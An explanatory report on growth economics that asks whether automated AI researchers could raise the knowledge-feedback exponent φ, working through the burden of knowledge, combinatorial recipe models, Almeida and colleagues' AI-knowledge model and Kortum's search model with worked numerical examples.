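# Whether automated researchers change how much past knowledge helps future research

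## The knowledge-feedback exponent and what it combines

Economists who study long-run growth model knowledge as something people produce. Researchers use their own effort and existing knowledge to produce new ideas, which add to the stock of knowledge available to later researchers. In most of these models, a single number determines how much the existing stock speeds up or slows down further discovery. Economists write this number as φ (phi), and here it is called the knowledge-feedback exponent.

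Economists have estimated the exponent φ from human research, and a human researcher can learn only a small and shrinking share of existing knowledge. AI systems now do some research work and can take in far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. Automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do research tasks with little or no human direction, might change φ itself, or they might only find ideas faster for a while with φ unchanged. Which of these happens depends on what φ measures.

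### The idea production function

The exponent belongs to an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is the new knowledge added each year. L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work. The constant δ (delta) covers everything else that affects research productivity. The parallel-effort exponent, λ (lambda), is the percentage rise in new knowledge when the number of researchers rises by one per cent. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004), a handbook chapter on the economics of knowledge, suggests that λ is below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's results. The exponent φ (phi) is the percentage change in new knowledge when the existing stock rises by one per cent and research effort stays the same.

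Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 100 units of knowledge, both exponents are 0.5, and δ is 0.1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the field produces 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 new units a year, and its knowledge grows by 10 per cent. If the field quadruples its staff to 400, output only doubles, to 20 units. If instead the staff stays at 100 and the stock of knowledge reaches 400 units, output also doubles to 20, because past knowledge has made each researcher twice as productive. But 20 new units on a stock of 400 is growth of only 5 per cent, half the earlier rate.

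Knowledge can help research in absolute terms even as percentage growth slows. The value of φ determines which of several patterns a field follows. In every case in the table, the research force is fixed and the stock of knowledge starts at 100 units, with 10 new units a year at first.

| φ | New units a year at a stock of 400 | Growth rate at that point | Years to go from 100 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
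| 1 | 40 | 10% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5% | 20 |
| 0 | 10 | 2.5% | 30 |
| −1 | 2.5 | 0.6% | 75 |

A fixed group of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate forever if φ = 1, but not if φ is below 1. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) gives the long-run path for exponents between 0 and 1. With fixed inputs, knowledge grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/(1 − φ), so it grows with the square of time at φ = 0.5 and linearly at φ = 0. The same algebra applies to negative exponents, where knowledge increases by smaller amounts over time. At φ = −1, it grows with the square root of time.

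Many papers replace φ with β = 1 − φ, the difficulty parameter. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge as δ L^λ A^(−β), so β measures how fast the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises as knowledge grows. If λ = 1, a field that has doubled its knowledge needs twice as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate when β = 1, and four times as many when β = 2. Jones (2021) says in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that he goes back and forth between the two forms. β is convenient because it is positive, while the sign of φ shows directly whether past discoveries help or hinder.

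The two forms have also caused confusion about the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find". Some writers use it whenever φ is below 1, which means that each further *per cent* is harder to get. Others mean that φ is below 0, where each further *unit* is harder to get. In the table's second row, the phrase is true only in the percentage sense.

Even the sign of φ depends on how one measures knowledge. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which applies the same equation to AI research, notes that the level of technology has no natural units, so researchers can estimate parameters such as β from data only up to a common scale. Suppose one economist measures a field's knowledge as A and finds φ = 0.5, while a colleague uses the fourth root of A. The colleague will find a β four times as large, 2 instead of 0.5, and therefore φ = −1, even though they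 agree about every event in the field's history. Such a change of index doesn't affect whether φ is below 1, but it does change the exact value, so estimates from productivity statistics, patents and chip density should be compared with care.

### Growth when the research force grows

Research forces have not stood still, and a growing one can offset the rising difficulty. The growth rate δ L^λ A^(−β) stays constant if L^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β. When the number of researchers grows at a rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of knowledge. Setting the two equal gives the long-run growth rate of knowledge:

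g = λn / (1 − φ)

The formula holds for any φ below 1. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which corresponds to φ = −1.4, and takes research effort to have grown by about 4 per cent a year. Long-run growth is then 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year.

The constant δ does not appear in the formula, so the formula distinguishes two kinds of improvement that are easy to confuse. A **level change** multiplies research output by a constant, while an **exponent change** alters how output responds to every later addition to knowledge.

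If a new instrument doubled δ overnight in the example just given, growth would jump from 1.25 to 2.5 per cent. Knowledge would then accumulate faster, but research would also get harder faster, and half of the extra growth would disappear in less than fourteen years. Growth would eventually return to 1.25 per cent, with a stock of knowledge about a third larger than it would otherwise have been. Jones makes the same point about schooling. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it, they are all more productive by a constant factor, but their productivity does not keep rising. A single step in automation can have the same effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones consider a one-time rise in the share of research tasks that machines perform, in a model where the remaining human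 tasks are hard to do without. If φ is below 1, long-run growth returns to its earlier rate.

Now suppose instead that φ rises by one, from −1.4 to −0.4, with output unchanged on the day of the change. Once the stock of knowledge has doubled, a given effort yields twice what it would have at that stock under the old exponent, and after a tenfold rise it yields ten times as much. Long-run growth settles at about 2.1 per cent instead of 1.25. The exponent change has the more lasting effect, but it can be very slow to build. A tenfold level change would raise output by more than this one until knowledge had grown tenfold, which takes about 115 years at 2 per cent a year, so someone who cares about the next decade might reasonably care more about the level.

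### When growth speeds up

The long-run formula takes the growth of the research force as given from outside, in practice from population. Automated researchers may break that assumption, because better technology can itself supply more research effort: a more efficient AI model lets the same computers run more copies. Call this automation feedback. In the simplest case effort rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L in the idea production function gives

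dA/dt = c A^(λ + φ)

where c is a constant. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to A^(λ + φ − 1), and it rises as knowledge accumulates whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, or equivalently whenever λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, every doubling of knowledge raises the growth rate by about 19 per cent. With φ = −1.4, every doubling cuts it by about two thirds in spite of the feedback; with a fixed research force the cut would be about four fifths.

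*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) expresses this balance as the returns to research effort, r, which is λ/β in the present notation. If r is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates for as long as r stays above 1. Aghion and colleagues show that when λ = 1, the condition for acceleration reduces to φ above 0, and knowledge in the model then becomes infinite at a finite date. However, it is a strong assumption that effort is proportional to knowledge. In Tadepalli's model, a one per cent gain in AI technology raises the research input from a given stock of computers by η per cent. Acceleration then requires that λη exceed β and that the share of research tasks only humans can do shrink fast enough.

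None of this changes φ. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, so they count as part of L. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) likewise get explosive growth from two feedback loops, which have to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. One loop runs between fields of research, and in the other, higher output funds more research.

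*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways in which new knowledge depends on old. The direct effect, φ, is the response of new ideas to existing knowledge with research spending and staff held fixed. The indirect effect arises because more knowledge raises output, and a constant fraction of output goes into research. The sum of the two effects is the effective exponent. Suppose the direct effect is −0.2, a one per cent rise in knowledge raises output by one per cent, and a one per cent rise in research spending yields 0.5 per cent more ideas. The effective exponent is then −0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. An observer who saw only the totals would conclude that knowledge helps research, even though it hinders any given team with a given budget. We can therefore infer little about φ from evidence that AI has sped up a field unless we know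 how much effort went in.

### Two forces inside one number

Even in its strict sense, φ combines two effects. One is the help past knowledge gives new research, which economists call standing on shoulders. A chemist with a periodic table gets more from a day in the laboratory than one without. The other is fishing-out, in which researchers find the easier ideas and fewer remain to be discovered. Jones compares this to a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. Tadepalli gives examples from AI research. A developer can remove duplicated text from training data, or correct the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, but each of those gains is available only once.

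In Jones's words φ "nets out" these two effects, and a net figure hides its parts. An exponent of −1.4 could come from a little help and a moderately fast thinning, or from a great deal of help and a thinning that is faster still. For forecasting a research system that stays as it is, the difference hardly matters. It matters a good deal if someone proposes to replace the researchers, because help from past knowledge reaches a discovery only through a researcher who has taken that knowledge in, while the number of fish left in the pond would seem to have nothing to do with who is fishing. (Whether that last part is true is one of the things in dispute.)

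*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) makes a similar distinction between the ways AI can enter the equation. In two of its models, AI makes researchers more productive or increases their effective number. In another, AI works through the standing-on-shoulders effect, as a machine able to read an entire literature would seem to do.

How much help a researcher gets from the stock of knowledge depends on absorptive capacity, a term from the study of companies. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to see the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability rests largely on what the firm already knows in related areas, which is one reason firms with their own research laboratories make better use of other people's results. This report uses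 the term more broadly, to mean the ability of any researcher or organisation to find, understand and use existing knowledge.

The extension is a small one, because Cohen and Levinthal based their account of firms on the psychology of individual learning. People store new facts by linking them to concepts they already hold, so the more someone knows about a subject, the more easily they learn more about it. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who learned it from scratch. Brief exposure to material does little by itself. A firm's capacity is also more than the sum of its employees' capacities, since findings have to get from the people who understand them to the people who can use them, and these people need enough common background to talk. A machine that has processed every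 paper in a field has had the exposure, but evidence is needed to show how much it can link new findings to what it already holds and convey them to those who can use them.

Human researchers' absorptive capacity is limited by the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that a person must learn before adding to a field. As this burden grows, people train for longer or specialize more narrowly, and each understands a smaller share of existing knowledge.

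These ideas suggest writing the exponent as a difference:

φ = a − f

The access elasticity, a, is the percentage rise in the knowledge one researcher can use when the total stock of knowledge rises by one per cent. The thinning elasticity, f, is the percentage fall in discoveries per unit of effort that the same rise causes through fishing-out alone. Jones's equation has only the net figure; this report splits it to separate researchers' access to knowledge from the depletion of ideas. The split assumes, as a simplification, that a researcher's output rises in proportion to the knowledge that researcher can use. If one per cent more usable knowledge raised output by only half a per cent, a would count for half as much in the net figure.

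Suppose a field has 100,000 papers and a good researcher can work with 1,000 of them. If the literature doubles and the researcher can still work with only 1,000 papers, a is 0. If the number rises to 2,000, a is 1, and if it rises to about 1,400, a is 0.5. A machine that can work with 50,000 papers, but never more than that however large the literature becomes, has fifty times the researcher's initial level of usable knowledge, but its a is 0. A far weaker machine that could always work with 2 per cent of the literature would have an a of 1. The exponent φ reflects how a reader's usable knowledge grows as the literature grows, which can't be determined from the number of papers the reader can use at one time.

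An example with invented values illustrates the possible stakes. Let φ be −1.4, as before, and suppose that human researchers have an a of 0.3, which makes f equal to 1.7. If automated researchers had an a of 1 and faced the same f, φ would rise to −0.7. With the same λ and the same 4 per cent growth in effort, long-run growth would rise from 1.25 to nearly 1.8 per cent a year. The sum φ + λ would still be far below 1, so the growth of knowledge would not accelerate even if effort rose in proportion to knowledge. With a smaller f, the same rise in a could bring the sum above 1. The question is therefore whether φ would change if AI changed a, and if so, by how much and for how long.

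## The view that the exponent depends on what researchers can absorb

On one view, estimates of φ depend as much on human researchers as on ideas themselves, so the exponent would change if the researchers did. The economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University (not Charles Jones, who wrote *Growth and Ideas*) set out the central premise, the burden of knowledge, in 2009. The stock of knowledge keeps growing, but everyone is born knowing none of it and has one lifetime to learn. Researchers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or train more narrowly, which leaves more of the useful knowledge known only to other people.

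On this view, research per person could slow down even if there were endless ideas left to discover, because each person would be working with a smaller share of what is already known. The argument predicts that people will finish doctorates later and work in larger teams, and both have happened. If it explains most of the slowdown, then the main cause is a limit on how much people can absorb, which automated researchers might not share.

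### Reading everything

Benjamin Jones applied the argument to AI in *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. He compared research to walking down a long hallway of closed doors. Opening a door takes effort, and most lead to a broom closet, though a few lead to a palace. People mostly try the doors near their own expertise, because they can't judge which doors further away are promising.

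He also describes creativity as combination. People put existing things together in a new way, and if the result is useful, it becomes an ingredient for others. Even a handful of ingredients allows more combinations than anyone could try, so inventors rely on judgement about which ones belong together. That judgement comes from expertise, which the burden of knowledge makes harder to acquire. He quotes Einstein, who in 1932 lamented that "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited", and he cites a recent study in which researchers who moved to unfamiliar topics did worse work, by a margin that has widened since the 1970s.

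AI models, by contrast, train on all available text. In Jones's words, "They read everything", so they have a much broader set of ingredients to combine, and each question put to them costs very little. If the literature doubles, a new model trained on it will have read twice as much as the last one, so a would be 1 if models could use everything they read.

The talk offers less evidence for this part of the argument than its examples suggest. Jones points to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that trained on the known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones, and to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But he later says in the same event that these are specialised tools, with a limited set of ingredients chosen for one problem. Large language models are the systems trained on everything. He finds them interesting because they bring together distant subjects,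 but warns that they make mistakes, which users will find hardest to catch outside their own fields. He ends more cautiously than he began, because research needs many steps besides having the idea.

An automated researcher's speed and coverage are easier to demonstrate than its judgement. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on AI agents in social science, estimates that a human researcher spends two to three weeks reading and synthesising 100 to 200 papers on a topic. The literature-review tool it describes searches a library of 20,000 items in seconds and writes a thematic synthesis in under ten minutes. The paper also reports that the tool cannot tell which findings matter or deserve belief, and that it lacks what sociologists of science call metaknowledge, a sense of a field's shared beliefs, preferences and strategies. A machine may therefore be able to use much less than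 it reads. The effect on the exponent depends on whether that gap widens as the literature grows.

### A model built on combinations

*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) had already turned the argument into a growth model, and it is the most explicit case for tying φ to absorption. In the model, a single researcher can reach A^a of the world's A pieces of knowledge. The paper writes this exponent as φ, but it corresponds to the access elasticity, written a here. The paper assumes that a is between 0 and 1, so each researcher reaches more pieces as the stock grows, but a smaller share of the total.

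The pieces within reach include those a researcher has memorised and those he or she could find when needed, so libraries, databases and search engines all affect a. With a = 0.5 and a stock of a million pieces, one person reaches 1,000 of them, or 0.1 per cent. The table compares this with a researcher whose a is 0.8.

| Stock of knowledge | Pieces within reach, a = 0.5 | Share | Pieces within reach, a = 0.8 | Share |
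|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1,585 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63,000 | 6.3% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2,500,000 | 2.5% |

The next step is to count combinations. Any given combination either includes a piece or leaves it out, so a researcher who can reach A^a pieces has

Z = 2^(A^a)

possible combinations. (The count includes single pieces and the empty set, a small inaccuracy that the authors accept.) For the researcher with 1,000 pieces, Z is a number with 302 digits. Every additional piece doubles it. If the world's stock grows by 1 per cent, this researcher's reach rises from 1,000 to about 1,005 pieces, and the number of combinations rises 32-fold.

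Nearly all of these combinations are worthless, and people have already found some of the good ones. Agrawal and colleagues therefore need a rule for how many new discoveries a researcher gets from Z combinations. They use

discoveries per researcher = b (Z^θ − 1) / θ

where b is a constant for general skill at discovery, and θ (theta) governs both fishing-out and complexity. A high θ means that a large space of combinations yields many discoveries. Physical limits on what can work would lower θ, as would the sheer difficulty of finding the good combinations among the bad, or an unlucky path that has led a whole field into a dead end. As θ approaches 0, the expression approaches b ln Z, the natural logarithm of the number of combinations multiplied by b.

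With 1,000 pieces in reach, raising θ from 0 to just 0.01 increases the number of discoveries from 693b to about 102,000b. In any real field, θ seems unlikely to stay far above zero for long. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls as knowledge accumulates and eventually goes to zero, because the number of combinations grows so quickly that complexity overwhelms any method of searching them.

Since the logarithm of 2^(A^a) is just A^a times ln 2, the exponential disappears in this limiting case. Adding L researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, gives

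dA/dt = b ln 2 · L^λ A^a

This is the standard idea production function, with b ln 2 replacing δ and the access elasticity replacing φ. Growth models had used the equation for decades with little explanation of its exponent. Here the exponent comes entirely from how a researcher's access to knowledge grows with the stock of knowledge.

### Better access and better prediction

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish AI tools that help people find existing knowledge from those that predict which combinations will work. BenchSci, in the first group, searches millions of papers for reports on how well compounds such as antibodies perform in experiments, so that scientists can choose the right ones. Atomwise, in the second, predicts which molecules might make good drugs. In the model, tools for finding knowledge raise a, while prediction tools raise b or θ.

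Long-run growth in the limiting case is λn / (1 − a), where n is again the growth rate of the research force. The formula includes access, a, but not b. With λ = 0.75 and n = 4 per cent, as before, and a = 0.5, the number of pieces of knowledge grows by 6 per cent a year in the long run, though economic productivity can grow much more slowly. If a prediction tool doubles b, growth jumps to 12 per cent and then falls back towards 6 per cent. The stock of knowledge ends up four times as large as it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate is the same.

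Now suppose that a search tool raises a from 0.5 to 0.6 when the stock stands at a million pieces. Each researcher can then reach nearly 4,000 pieces instead of 1,000, so growth jumps fourfold, from about 6 per cent to about 24. Growth then declines in this case too. It is still above 10 per cent after thirty years and eventually settles at 7.5 per cent, so in this model part of the gain from better access is permanent.

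In the extreme case, a researcher can use all past knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues exclude this case by keeping a below 1, but an AI that had absorbed the whole literature and kept up with it would have an a of 1. The growth rate would then be b ln 2 · L^λ. This is the φ = 1 case, in which growth continues even with a fixed number of researchers and accelerates if their number grows. The standard equation supports no stronger claim for the importance of reading.

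The result that access has a permanent effect and prediction a temporary one depends heavily on the authors' assumptions. They assume that complexity makes every prediction tool ineffective in the long run, but nothing in the model reduces access in the same way. They could equally have assumed that a falls as the literature becomes harder to search or understand. They say they find the limiting case appealing because it avoids unbounded growth. If θ settled at any positive value, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit, and prediction would matter more than access. In their conclusion, they treat a broad change of this kind in how knowledge is produced as a possible route to an economic singularity, meaning a sharp and self-reinforcing acceleration of growth.

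Even if θ goes to zero, growth still explodes unless θ falls at least as fast as A^a rises. If it falls more slowly, the product of the two, which appears as an exponent in the discovery rule, keeps growing. With a = 0.5, θ must at least halve every time the stock of knowledge A quadruples.

Better access makes this condition harder to meet. If θ falls in proportion to A^(−0.6), the model converges to the standard equation when a = 0.5 but explodes when a = 0.7. In this respect, the combinatorial argument for AI readers is stronger than the long-run formula suggests, because the effect of wide enough access could exceed that of the complexity that is supposed to limit it. But this conclusion depends on how fast θ falls, which Agrawal and colleagues do not estimate.

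### Teams

Human researchers already get around the limits of one mind by working together. Jones contrasts the Wright brothers, two leading aeronauts of their time, with a modern airliner, whose engines alone take specialists from about thirty doctoral disciplines to design and manufacture. If teams can pool what their members know, perhaps an AI that has read everything adds little to what a large enough team could do.

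In the team version of the model, a team of m people with no overlap in what they know can reach m times A^a pieces. An organiser can form a team only with people he or she has a relationship with. Each such relationship exists with some probability p, and better communication raises p. If each researcher can join only one team, the average team has pL / (1 + p) members. With 50 researchers and p = 0.1, that makes eleven teams of between four and five people. (The setup has an odd side effect. The number of teams depends only on p, so 5,000 researchers would also form eleven teams, with about 455 members each.)

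When θ is above zero, researchers can make far more discoveries by pooling their knowledge. If two researchers each know 1,000 pieces of knowledge, with no overlap, the number of combinations available to the pair is the square of the number available to either alone. With θ = 0.01, the pair makes about a thousand times as many discoveries as either would alone. Prediction tools and teamwork reinforce each other because a good search method is more useful when there are more combinations to search.

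In the limiting case, a team of ten reaches ten times as much knowledge as one person and makes ten times as many discoveries, so each member is no more productive than a person working alone. Agrawal and colleagues then allow for team members knowing some of the same things and for different teams making the same discovery. With these additions, the ease of forming teams affects the amount of research output, but the exponent on A is still a. Easier collaboration therefore produces a level change but does not affect the long-run growth rate.

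In the model, a team adds its members' reach but also uses their time, whereas an AI reader with a higher a gets more from each addition to the literature without more staff. Real teams might do better than the model implies if they became more specialised and efficient as the literature grew. Benjamin Jones expects human teams to get smaller, other things equal, as researchers replace some of their colleagues with AI. Smaller teams would be consistent with wider individual reach, but they could also result from cheaper help with coding and writing.

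### What the limiting case leaves out

A sceptic would attack the model's account of fishing-out. Agrawal and colleagues note that many useful combinations will already be part of existing knowledge, and they use θ to represent both this effect and complexity. Fishing-out is at its worst in the model when θ = 0, but a researcher still makes b ln 2 discoveries for every piece of knowledge within reach. A researcher who can reach 10,000 pieces in a world of 100 million therefore makes ten times as many discoveries as one who could reach 1,000 in a world of one million, even though 99 million more discoveries have already been made.

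The limiting equation has no thinning elasticity, so f is zero and the general relation φ = a − f reduces to φ = a. Access alone then sets the exponent, but only because the equation contains nothing else that could set it. The model describes precisely how absorption could govern φ, but it provides no independent evidence that absorption does so.

Comparing the model with estimates reveals the missing term. Because a lies between 0 and 1, the limiting case cannot produce a negative φ. Yet Almeida and colleagues cite an estimate of −2.1 for the United States, which Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that the estimate measures knowledge by economic productivity, while the model counts pieces, and that the sign of φ depends on the measure. If a is 0.5 and productivity rises by about 0.16 per cent for each 1 per cent more pieces, an exponent of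 0.5 in pieces becomes −2.1 in productivity. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that supports this reply, in which the number of scientific papers grows by 8 to 9 per cent a year, far faster than productivity.

The same −2.1 also fits a case in which productivity rises one for one with pieces and fishing-out is severe, with a = 0.5 and f = 2.6. Past growth alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases, but they respond very differently to better readers. If f is zero and AI raises a from 0.5 to 0.75, long-run growth doubles, because the denominator, 1 − a, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If f is 2.6, the same change lowers the denominator, 1 − a + f, from 3.1 to 2.85, and growth rises by only 9 per cent. Anyone who expects AI readers to transform growth through φ therefore needs a reason to think that f is small, as the combinatorial model assumes.

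A further problem is that Agrawal and colleagues write reach as A^a, with no constant in front, so any improvement in access has to appear as a rise in a. A search engine might double what a researcher can find, whatever the size of the stock, for example from 1,000 pieces of knowledge to 2,000 when one million exist. This would be a level change, because the elasticity a would stay the same. But fitting the formula at that moment would give a rise in a from 0.5 to 0.55, and predicted long-run growth would rise permanently from 6 to almost 6.7 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues list Google among the technologies that should raise a, so they may be counting one-off gains of this sort as lasting ones.

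In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl still describe AI as a tool for searching large spaces of combinations, but they now divide research into stages and expect the gains to vary between stages and between fields, such as data-rich biology and physics, where anomalies are scarce. They also now treat human judgement as indispensable wherever data are sparse or a task needs a sense of context. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a different model of recombination, automation beyond a certain point slows the growth of knowledge.

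### An exponent that rises with AI

In the combinatorial model, AI changes the parameter a once, from outside the model. In one version of their model, Almeida and colleagues instead let the exponent change continuously as AI improves. They base this on the idea that AI helps to summarise, organise and combine earlier work, so a society with more AI gets more out of what it already knows.

They divide knowledge into two stocks. One is general knowledge, which makes workers more productive, and the other is knowledge about AI. Each has its own researchers and its own production function. For AI knowledge the exponent is fixed, but for general knowledge it is

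φ = ln(c + AI knowledge / general knowledge)

where c is a constant. As AI knowledge grows relative to general knowledge, the model moves from fishing-out, with φ below 0, through a middle stage in which past knowledge helps but growth still depends on more researchers, to φ = 1, where it no longer does. This is close to what an advocate of AI readers would predict, and the transition happens without any change in human ability.

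In their US simulations, Almeida and colleagues start with 0.81 units of AI knowledge for every 32.1 units of general knowledge, a ratio of about 0.025. They take both figures from Igna and Venturini's research on firms' patents. The economy's starting stage then depends on c.

| c | φ at the starting ratio | Ratio at which φ reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 | 2.72 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
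| 3 | 1.11 | already above 1 |

With c = 0, past knowledge severely hinders research, more than in the US estimate of −2.1. With c = 1 it is almost neutral, and with c = 3 general knowledge would grow explosively with hardly any AI. Almeida and colleagues call c arbitrary and acknowledge that one can't say in advance which stage will prevail, yet they set it to zero "without loss of generality" when they analyse the model. Moving from c = 0 to c = 1 raises the initial output of new ideas about 380,000-fold, given 32.1 units of general knowledge and everything else equal.

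The ratio is hardly better supported than the constant. Counting patents differently, or changing which ones count as AI patents, would change the starting φ. The formula includes no data on how well anyone uses past research. It expresses the hypothesis that better AI raises the exponent, and the logarithm is just one convenient function among many that could represent it.

Almeida and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an explosion of growth is not imminent, and their reasoning does not depend much on the starting point. The ratio has general knowledge in its denominator, so when AI knowledge pulls ahead, φ rises and general knowledge grows faster, which stops the ratio from rising further. If general knowledge pulls ahead, φ falls and its growth slows. In the long run the two stocks grow at the same rate, and φ stays constant. The growth rate of AI knowledge depends on the number of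 AI researchers, which follows population, so the long-run growth of general knowledge also depends on population.

With the parameters Almeida and colleagues use, φ for general knowledge approaches 0.86 when c is 0, 1 or 2. They give AI knowledge a difficulty parameter of 0.14, which makes its exponent 0.86. They also give both kinds of research the same λ, 0.1, and let both research forces grow at 1 per cent a year, so the two stocks can grow at the same rate only if their exponents are equal. Across these three values of c, only the final ratio between the stocks differs. At c = 3 there is no such balance.

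In a model that its authors present as evidence against an explosion, AI raises the exponent φ from −3.7 to 0.86 when c is zero. Long-run growth is about 0.7 per cent a year at the final value, compared with 0.02 per cent if φ had stayed at its initial value. The headline conclusion therefore does not imply that AI leaves the exponent unchanged, because growth can be steady even after a large rise in φ, provided that φ stays below 1 and the number of researchers grows no faster than the population.

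In the simulations, both kinds of knowledge first grow much faster than their long-run rate, then slow down, and Almeida and colleagues conclude that AI could cause explosive growth only in the very short run. The size of the early surge means little, because they set both productivity constants to 1 for simplicity and do not fit them to observed growth. They also apply official projections in which US population growth falls from 0.5 per cent a year to −1 per cent by the end of the century, and long-run growth of knowledge falls with it until it turns negative. The negative rates can't be literally right, because the equations only add knowledge, and with a shrinking research force those additions would approach zero.

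The reliance on population is the weakest part of the case today. Almeida and colleagues, writing in January 2024, assumed that all researchers are people and dismissed machines that could replace human researchers in general as science fiction. If AI systems did the AI research instead, and effort rose in proportion to AI knowledge, AI knowledge would accelerate if λ and its exponent added up to more than 1. With the values above, the sum is 0.96, just short. But in another of their three models, Almeida and colleagues set λ to 0.8 and borrow a difficulty parameter of 0.4 for AI from estimates for the semiconductor industry. The exponent is then 0.6 and the sum is 1.4, so AI knowledge would accelerate even though the exponent stayed constant.

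## The view that fishing-out belongs to the ideas

The opposing view focuses on f, the fishing-out term in φ = a − f. It holds that good ideas become scarcer at the same rate whether the next researcher is a person with access to a thousand papers or a machine with access to all of them. Reading earlier work tells researchers what others have found, so they waste less time, but it doesn't add to the ideas left to find.

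If fishing-out is a property of the ideas themselves, automated researchers would bring only a level change. They would reach the remaining ideas sooner and then meet the same rising difficulty. The main support for this view comes from models that treat research as a search.

### Drawing from a fixed distribution

The economist Samuel Kortum published the standard model of this kind in 1997, having set out an earlier version in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994). He wanted to explain three trends in the United States over about three decades: industry had hired far more scientists and engineers, and manufacturing productivity had kept rising, yet the number of patents going to domestic inventors had stayed roughly flat.

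In the model, researchers have ideas at random times. Each idea is a technique for making some good, and its quality is a draw from a probability distribution. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for that good. That distribution never changes, so as the best technique improves, less of the distribution lies above it and finding a better one takes more draws.

New records quickly become rare. Among N independent draws from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the Nth draw is a record with probability 1/N. The expected number of records is about 7.5 in the first thousand draws and 14.4 in the first million, so the last 999,000 draws add only about seven. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) gives the example of temperatures in Palo Alto. If the climate has no trend, the chance that today's temperature sets a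 record is one divided by the number of days observed. The rule holds for any continuous distribution, even one with a ceiling.

It also holds no matter who makes the draws. Suppose people make the first 999 draws and a machine that has read the report on each one makes the next. If the machine draws from the same distribution, its chance of a record is still one in a thousand. It may well draw faster, but the chance of a record will still fall with each draw as before.

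The size of each improvement does depend on the distribution, and in particular on its upper tail, which determines how quickly high values become rare. Kortum had to reconcile a flat number of patents with steady percentage growth, so the average patent had to be a constant percentage improvement. He proved that this requires a Pareto distribution, also called a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a quality x falls in proportion to x^(−α). The tail index, α, is higher when good techniques are rarer. After N draws the best technique is roughly proportional to N^(1/α), and if L researchers each draw at a steady rate, the idea production function becomes

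dA/dt = c L A^(1 − α)

where A is the quality of the best technique and c is a constant. A 1 per cent rise in A makes a new best α per cent harder to find, but each new best is also 1 per cent larger in absolute terms. Thus φ = 1 − α, with a equal to zero and f equal to α − 1. The exponent of −1.4 from the earlier examples corresponds to an α of 2.4.

That exponent does not depend on any property of the researchers. If machines made ten times as many draws a year, the best technique would eventually be about 2.6 times as good as it would otherwise have been, but its long-run growth rate would be the same.

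### Many recipes, few good ones

In the combinatorial model from the last section, new discoveries become ingredients for further ones, so the number of things to try may grow faster than good ones become rarer. Jones combined the two processes in one model, where M ingredients again make 2^M combinations, or recipes. Each recipe's productivity is drawn from a single fixed distribution, and the economy uses the best recipe it has evaluated. At a seminar on such calculations, the economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

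Kortum's power law is a generous assumption, because very good techniques remain fairly common in its tail. Jones assumes thinner tails, such as those of the exponential or normal distribution. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding a given value falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time that value rises by 1. The expected best of N recipes is then about ln N + 0.58, so doubling the number tried adds ln 2, or about 0.69. With a power-law tail, doubling instead multiplies the expected best by 2^(1/α), which is 1.41 when α is 2. The two distributions are on different scales, so only the percentage gains in this table are comparable.

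| Recipes tried | Expected best, exponential tail | Gain from trying twice as many | Expected best, power-law tail (α = 2) | Gain from trying twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 9% | 56 | 41% |
| 1 million | 14.4 | 5% | 1,770 | 41% |
| 1 billion | 21.3 | 3% | 56,000 | 41% |

Suppose people have tried a million recipes and machines go on to try a billion. With the power law, the best recipe becomes about 32 times as good, while with the exponential tail it improves by less than half. A normal distribution has an even thinner tail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial models of innovation, gives the odds for a standard normal distribution: when the best productivity so far is 0, one new combination in two beats it, and when it is 1, about one in six does. Once the best has reached 5, finding a better combination takes more than three million tries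 on average.

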